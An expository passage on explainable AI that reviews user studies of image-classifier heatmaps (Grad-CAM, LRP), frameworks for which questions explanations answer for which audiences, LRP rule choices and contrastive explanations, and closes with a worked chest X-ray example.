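For a heatmap to help, the cause of the error also has to be somewhere in the image. Heatmaps helped people judge classifiers that relied on a misleading background, but not classifiers with wrongly labelled training data or partly random weights. They also didn't help people understand why a classifier confused two similar classes, as with the foxes. A heatmap is therefore worth showing to someone who suspects that the classifier relies on the wrong part of the image, but is unlikely to explain why a classifier makes mistakes when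 it uses the right part.

Müller found six studies that supplemented heatmaps with information about what the classifier had detected, for example by showing similar images or naming concepts. In all six, the combination was more useful than a heatmap alone. *ConEx* (2026) also links heatmaps to concepts and includes a study in which 58 people described the highlighted concepts in their own words. If their descriptions agree, the map probably conveys what the classifier detected as well as where.

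Only one of the review's 68 studies examined the effect of expertise in the subject of the images, and two examined expertise in AI. In one of the latter two, which involved recognising everyday objects, AI experts gained no more from heatmaps than laypeople did.

### The same scores in different pictures

The way a heatmap's scores are displayed affects what people see. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed Grad-CAM scores to 90 people in three groups. One group saw ordinary heatmaps, another saw contour lines, and the third saw masks that revealed only the pixels above a cut-off. For each of 60 images, participants saw nine versions with different display settings and selected all those that captured the object well.

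When the scores matched the object poorly, the type of display made little difference. As the match improved, people accepted more of the heatmaps and contours than of the masks. For each 0.1 increase in the overlap between the highlighted region and the object, they accepted about 0.8 more of the nine heatmaps, 0.9 more of the contour pictures and 0.4 more of the masks. People could disregard weakly coloured areas in the heatmaps and contours, but a mask shows every pixel above the cut-off as equally important.

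People were also more tolerant of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. They accepted 3.6 versions on average when the highlighted region extended beyond the object, and 2.4 when it covered only part of the object. This is a judgement of plausibility, and it could be risky because a map that spreads from a horse onto the grass may look acceptable even if the classifier is using the grass.

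Heatmap colours also matter, though so far mainly for how hard the task feels. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) asked 455 people online to judge from heatmaps whether a classifier's predictions were correct. Of these, 78 reported a visual impairment, most often colour blindness. The heatmaps came from LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME, which estimates each region's importance by altering the image. They used three colour schemes: blue-white-red, the similar but softer Coolwarm, and Cividis, designed for people with colour vision deficiency.

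Average accuracy was 51.4%, close to chance, and didn't differ significantly between colour schemes or between people with and without an impairment. But people with an impairment felt less confident, found the task more effortful and considered themselves less efficient. The table shows the size of these gaps. Zero means that the two groups gave similar ratings, and 1 would mean that everyone without an impairment gave a better rating than everyone with one:

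| Colour scheme | Confidence | Effort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-white-red | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Labarta and colleagues conclude that the supposedly accessible colours did not close the gap and sometimes widened it. The claim that they widened it is doubtful. The p-values for Cividis and Coolwarm are much larger than expected for gaps of this size in groups of 377 and 78 people, which suggests that these rows are based on about a quarter as much data. In that case, the differences between Cividis and blue-white-red could be due to chance.

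The experiment also can't show whether better colours would help people judge a classifier more accurately. Participants performed close to chance with all three colour schemes, so the heatmaps may have lacked the information they needed, whatever the colours.

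## Which questions a heatmap answers for which users

Even an accurate heatmap can fail its viewers if it answers a question they didn't ask. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) sets out which questions different people have about an AI system and judges LRP heatmaps by whether they answer those questions.

### Opaque to whom

Whether a neural network is a black box depends on who is trying to understand it. Zednik uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know everything relevant to explaining it. What is relevant also depends on the person. An engineer can look up every weight in VGG-16 and still not know why it classified a photograph as a husky. A loan applicant has no use for the weights but may need to know that a low income led to the refusal.

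The possible questions come from David Marr, who studied vision in people and animals and described several levels of explanation in 1982:

- **What** does the system do? The answer describes which output it gives for which input.
- **Why** does it do that? The answer names the regularity in the world that the system tracks, such as the link between a shadow on the lung and pneumonia.
- **How** does it do it? The answer describes the steps between input and output.
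- **Where** does it happen? The answer names the hardware, or sometimes the country where a server stores the data.

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, supply the people. They distinguish six roles, and Zednik matches each role to the questions it mainly raises. For a hospital with an X-ray classifier, the result looks roughly like this:

| Role | Who it might be | Main question |
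|---|---|---|
| Creator | The engineers and the company that owns the software | How, where |
| Operator | Whoever enters the X-ray and receives the output | What |
| Executor | The doctor who decides on treatment | Why |
| Decision-subject | The patient | Why |
| Data-subject | Earlier patients whose X-rays trained the classifier | Why |
| Examiner | An auditor or medical regulator | Why |

The roles overlap. Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the executor in a medical case is the doctor, who is responsible for the treatment, or the patient, who gives final consent to it. A doctor who enters the X-ray into the software is also an operator, and becomes an examiner if they notice that it keeps missing fractures.

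*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises such schemes for treating roles as fixed and for confusing what people know with what they need. An auditor without an engineer's training may still want to inspect individual features. Zednik leaves out differences between people in the same role, such as the gastroenterologists who disagreed about the same heatmaps.

### What Zednik expects from a heatmap

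For an operator, a heatmap gives a detailed answer to "what?", because it shows which parts of the input the output depended on. Zednik's example is a loan system that reports an implausibly high risk. If the date of birth has a high score and the surname has a low one, an error in the date is a more likely cause than an error in the surname. Tomsett and colleagues also list LRP among the methods that could help operators.

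Creators can use the same information to decide what to change. Zednik suggests that if the pixels at the edge of the image have little relevance, an engineer might save memory by ignoring them or setting them to zero. The engineer would need to test this first, because a pixel that gets no credit can still affect the output. In the one-pixel model 2 ReLU(t) − 4 ReLU(t − 0.5), integrated gradients gives a white pixel no credit. Turning the pixel black leaves the output at 0, but turning it mid-grey raises the output to 1.

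Creators can't learn from a heatmap how to make a change inside the network. For that, Zednik recommends methods that identify what individual neurons detect. In one study he describes, researchers found the neurons that a network used to draw trees in pictures of churches, and removed the trees by switching those neurons off.

According to Zednik, a heatmap can answer "why did the classifier give this answer?" only if the highlighted pixels together look like something the viewer recognises. In LRP heatmaps of handwritten digits, the highlighted pixels resemble a 2 when the classifier answers "2", so Zednik concludes that the classifier gives this answer because the image shows a 2.

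He contrasts this with an old and probably invented story about a network that seemed to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. It had instead learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones, because one kind of tank had been photographed in sunshine and the other under cloud. A heatmap would probably highlight the clouds, which would help an officer deciding whether to fire and a court investigating the attack afterwards.

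Zednik accepts that a heatmap may be of little use when the classifier uses a pattern that people can't recognise or name. In such cases, he suggests trying simpler approximations of the classifier, such as LIME or a set of rules.

### Recognising the highlighted pixels is not enough

Zednik's condition is sensible, but a heatmap can meet it without explaining anything. Highlighted pixels that look like a 2 make the map plausible but don't show that it is faithful. Guided backpropagation marked most of a digit as evidence even for a network trained on shuffled labels. Zednik's inference from the heatmap to the network's reason therefore holds only if other tests have shown that the map is faithful.

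Even a faithful map may not show why the network chose its answer if viewers can't tell which feature of the highlighted part matters, as in the fox task. The tank story has a similar problem, because the network might have learned the brightness of the whole photograph. A heatmap would then have no particular region, such as a cloud, to highlight.

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, illustrate another gap with a traffic example. A system predicts congestion at a junction from camera images, using the simple rule that activity in a certain group of pixels makes congestion more likely. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, nobody can relate them to anything, which is Zednik's limit. But if they show the turn-off onto a road that leads to the junction, the rule makes sense, and an engineer can predict that it will fail when roadworks divert the traffic.

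To understand a heatmap, a viewer needs to recognise what it highlights and know how that relates to the outcome. For example, a heatmap for a model that predicts congestion at a junction might highlight a car park in another part of the city. Viewers would probably recognise the car park but not know why it should predict congestion at the junction. A radiologist may be able to explain how a highlighted shadow near the heart relates to the outcome, but a patient looking at the same heatmap usually can't.

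### Explanations with a purpose

Nyrup and Robinson define a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences required for some purpose. By this definition, whether a classifier is explainable depends on who the audience is, what it needs to achieve, which inferences that requires and who will provide the information.

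The main example is a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness. It is a linear function of only nine inputs, including measures of activity in known brain areas, and was 88% accurate on patients outside its training data. A neuroscientist can easily compare these inputs with earlier research, so the model is quite explainable for that purpose.

A heatmap over a brain scan wouldn't settle two questions that physicians may have about the same model. A physician deciding whether to use the model at a different hospital needs to know whether its predictions would be reliable for the new patients. Factors such as antidepressants and childhood poverty can affect activity in the brain areas the model uses, and nobody knows whether they would make its predictions unreliable for those patients. A physician treating one patient needs to know how far a blood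 test should change the prediction.

Some audiences may not want an explanation of individual outputs. Nyrup and Robinson cite a tool that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Clinicians didn't need the tool to identify the cause, because the treatment would be the same. They wanted to know what data it used, how its developers had tested it and which decisions it could support.

This approach starts from a purpose, whereas Zednik's starts from a role. It also allows for disagreement about the purpose. A company might want a heatmap to make doctors comfortable with its software, while the hospital wants it to help doctors catch mistakes. Assigning the question "why?" to doctors in general would hide that conflict.

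Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also starts from the audience but treats understanding as the goal of an explanation. A doctor or parole officer will never acquire a computer scientist's knowledge of a model, so the explanation has to fit what they know and how much time they have. It must also be reasonably accurate and make its limits clear.

Páez argues that real understanding requires some grasp of how a model works, and he groups heatmaps with methods that show only which inputs affect the output. His description fits occlusion better than LRP, which uses the network's internal connections. But an LRP map displays only each pixel's final share of the output score, so its viewer learns little more about the network's inner workings than the viewer of an occlusion map.

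### Telling people what satisfies them

If an explanation succeeds by serving its audience, a false one might succeed too. Nyrup and Robinson consider this objection using the example of an AI system that predicts a patient will not wake from a coma. If the relatives who ask why believe in astrology, and the explanation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, then an astrological explanation counts as a good one.

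Nyrup and Robinson accept this result but point out that the purpose is rarely so narrow. Relatives usually want a true story, and medical ethics requires doctors to give them one. Nyrup and Robinson prefer to argue openly about which purposes matter rather than make truth part of the definition of an explanation.

Somebody needs to state what a heatmap is for, which is easy to neglect because an unfaithful map can look as plausible as a faithful one. Most doctors would be satisfied with a map that outlines the tumour, regardless of what the classifier used, so a satisfaction survey would favour it. Páez warns that methods which only relate inputs to outputs are especially likely to follow users' preferences, and so to become biased and too simple.

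It is reasonable to choose which question a heatmap answers, and in how much detail, to suit its audience. Faithfulness limits this tailoring, because whether the answer is correct depends only on the classifier, not on who views the map.

### When a simplification is true enough

Applied strictly, that limit would rule out nearly every useful explanation, because an explanation simple enough for a doctor has to leave out most of what a network computes. Critics of simplified explanations argue that these explanations work differently from the model and sometimes contradict it, so people only think they understand the model.

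The usual reply is that science depends on simplifications of this kind. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract each other. These assumptions are false, but students who learn the law understand something real about pressure and temperature. Leaving out the attraction makes the law easy to use and signals that attraction hardly matters under ordinary conditions. Páez makes the same point with a subway map, which distorts distances but must show the lines, stations and interchanges correctly. He borrows a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin to argue that a model only has to be "true enough" for its purpose.

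This is a good defence of leaving things out, but it doesn't obviously cover a map that gets the sign of a contribution wrong. The two-input network from the explanation of LRP provides a test. At the input (1, 2) its output is 2, and raising x₁ from 1 to 1.2 lowers the output to 1.8. Two of the LRP rules simplify this in different ways:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Total | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
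| Epsilon, ε = 1 | −0.17 | 1.33 | 1.17 | Much of the output is missing |
| Z-plus | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 | x₁ seems to support the output |

Someone who wants to know which way the output will move can use the epsilon map, which gets the direction right but shrinks the magnitudes. The z-plus map has the right total but would lead the same person to expect a rise instead of a fall. It also gives the neuron h₂ no relevance, which suggests that h₂ doesn't matter, although the output would be 3 without it.

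A defender could reply that z-plus correctly measures something else, namely how much each input excited the neuron that supports the output. The map is then a fair simplification, but only for readers who know that this is what it measures.

Physicists also know roughly when the gas law stops working, for example when a gas is highly compressed. Heatmap users seldom have such guidance, so even a simplification that is usually harmless may fail without warning.

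### Stopping LRP early

Software could offer several maps if one can't serve every purpose. In a 2016 study of heatmap resolution, Bach and colleagues varied how far down the network LRP runs. They followed the network's weights only down to a chosen layer, then spread each neuron's relevance evenly over the part of the image it covers. Stopping at a higher layer gives a coarser map.

Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 2 covers four pixels. Full propagation might give them 3, −1, 0 and 0, while stopping early gives each 0.5. In both maps, the region's total is 2. But the coarser map, from stopping early, shows the second pixel as evidence for the class when it was evidence against the class, so that map supports conclusions only about the whole region.

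Bach and colleagues found that coarse and fine heatmaps reveal different things. For a photograph of a chair, the coarse map of the Fisher-vector classifier made it hard to tell what the classifier was using, while the fine map showed that it relied mostly on the chair. They suggest that in medicine, a coarse map could guide an expert to suspicious areas in a large tissue image, and a fine map could then help check the classifier's decision.

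Bach and colleagues compared the maps by eye and didn't test their proposal with doctors. The fine map is the weaker part of the proposal because, for the neural network, they used the alpha-beta rule with α = 2, whose maps hardly depend on a network's upper layers. An expert who used such a map to check a diagnosis might be looking at details that the lower layers respond to in any tissue.

### Choosing the rule to suit the goal

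Huang, Jamonnak and colleagues (2021), in *A Visual Designer of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation Models*, argue that no LRP setting is always best, because the right one depends on the image and the user's goal. Someone interested in a dog's eyes and ears needs different settings from someone interested in the shape of its body. Their software combines the common rules in one formula with ten adjustable numbers. Users can divide a network into segments, choose a rule for each and compare the resulting maps. They suggest, for example, raising α from 1 to 2 to bring out small but important features.

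Being able to change a heatmap's settings helps developers and students see how much the map depends on them. It also makes it easy to keep adjusting until the map looks right. A user who expects to see ears can probably find a setting that shows them. Huang and colleagues quote advice from LRP's developers to try a larger set of rules if the heatmaps are "unsatisfactory". The advice doesn't require the new heatmaps to reflect what the classifier computes.

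The software lets users check a map by blacking out the pixels that the map ranks highest, or by switching off neurons, and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes. These checks have the weaknesses of other removal tests, but they at least give users a reason besides appearance to prefer one map over another.

Tomsett and colleagues point out that an examiner investigating a past decision needs the same explanation that the system gave at the time. For an LRP map, the hospital would have to store either the map itself or the exact version of the network, together with the class, the rules and every adjustable number used to make it.

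### Why this and not that

The proposals discussed so far change how a map looks or how LRP divides the score. Elisha and colleagues instead change the score that the method explains. They sort questions, such as the earlier ones about the husky, by whether each is about one answer or a comparison, and whether it is about a single class or a group of classes.

Most heatmap methods need little modification to compare two classes or to explain a group of classes. To explain why the classifier scored class A higher than class B, the method starts from the difference between their scores, f_A − f_B. For a group of classes, it starts from the sum of their scores.

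The two-input network shows how much this can matter. Its first output was h₁ − h₂ = 2, and the second output added earlier was h₁ − 2h₂ = 1. The basic rule of LRP gives:

| Question | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Why the first output? | −1 | 3 |
| Why the second output? | −3 | 4 |
| Why the first and not the second? | 2 | −1 |

The last row is the first minus the second, and both its signs are the opposite of those in the first row. Although x₁ counts against the first output, it counts even more against the second, so it is the reason the first is higher. Someone who used the ordinary map to explain why the first output is higher than the second would get both signs wrong.

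This subtraction doesn't work with the z-plus rule. The rule's maps for the two outputs are (0.67, 1.33) and (0.33, 0.67), and their difference, (0.33, 0.67), makes x₂ look like the main reason for preferring the first output. Starting z-plus from the difference in scores instead gives (1, 0), which attributes the preference entirely to x₁. Software that compares classes by subtracting two maps can therefore mislead its users under some rules.

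Elisha and colleagues tested ten heatmap methods on four networks and three collections of photographs. They blacked out between 10% and 90% of each image in the order given by a map made for the question, and measured how the probabilities of the relevant classes changed. These are results for four of the five methods they used with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where higher is better:

| Method | Why this class, not that one? | Why this class, not others in its group? | Why this group? | Why this group, not that one? |
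|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated integrated attributions | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 |
| SHAP | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 |

The top-ranked method extends integrated gradients to several layers of the network. It also ranked first on vision transformers, followed by a method that combines attention with relevance propagation. Elisha and colleagues didn't test ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

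They conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes, because the scores in the last two columns are higher. But each column uses a different formula, so the comparison is unreliable. The "Why this group?" score is also hard to reconcile with its published definition, the average fall in probability over all the classes in the group. Each group has at least five classes whose probabilities add up to at most 100%, so the average fall can't exceed 20 percentage points, yet the reported scores reach 46.6.

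Comparisons within a column are more meaningful, but they weaken the case for separate scores, because the methods rank in the same order on all four questions and in nearly the same order on the ordinary deletion test. The experiment used a suitable map for every question but never compared it with the ordinary map, so it doesn't show that re-aiming a map helps. It also included no users. The best argument for the proposal is still the arithmetic, which shows that the questions can have opposite answers.

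### One X-ray for three users

An invented chest X-ray brings these choices together. A classifier gives it a score of 6 for pneumonia and 4 for heart failure, so it reports pneumonia. To keep the example simple, suppose that the contributions of the regions just add up, and that covering a region removes exactly its contribution:

| Region | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Pneumonia minus heart failure |
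|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow in the right lung | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Outline of the heart | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Hospital tag | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Rest of the image | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The developer wants to know whether the classifier uses a shortcut. The ordinary pneumonia map is enough to raise the suspicion, because the tag has the second-highest score on it. Covering the tag lowers the pneumonia score to 3.5 and changes the classifier's answer to heart failure. The developer now needs to know how the network detects the tag, which requires looking at its neurons or new training images rather than another heatmap.

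The doctor has already seen the shadow and is deciding between two diseases that can each cause it. The ordinary map is faithful, but it is brightest on the shadow, so it would probably reassure the doctor that the classifier had read the X-ray properly. The comparison map is far more useful because it shows that the shadow barely favours pneumonia, that the heart favours heart failure, and that the tag determined the classifier's choice. A coarse version would be enough if it kept the tag separate from the lung.

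In Zednik's scheme, the patient also asks why, but a patient can't judge a shadow on a lung or change the program. Elisha and colleagues suggest that patients might benefit from detailed maps of a lesion and clinicians from maps of whole organs, but they tested neither. Here one sentence would help the patient more than either map: "The program's answer depended on a label in the image, so a doctor should make the diagnosis without the program." Zednik allows for this kind of help when he compares complex explanations to expert testimony in court, where people rely on someone else to understand the evidence.

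All three answers come from the same numbers, so they can differ in detail without contradicting each other. If the supplier instead left the tag out of the doctor's map because doctors had complained about marks outside the body, the remaining shares would add up to −0.5, which favours heart failure, although the diagnosis shown with the map is pneumonia. The doctor would see only the colours, and the map would look more medical than it did with the tag.
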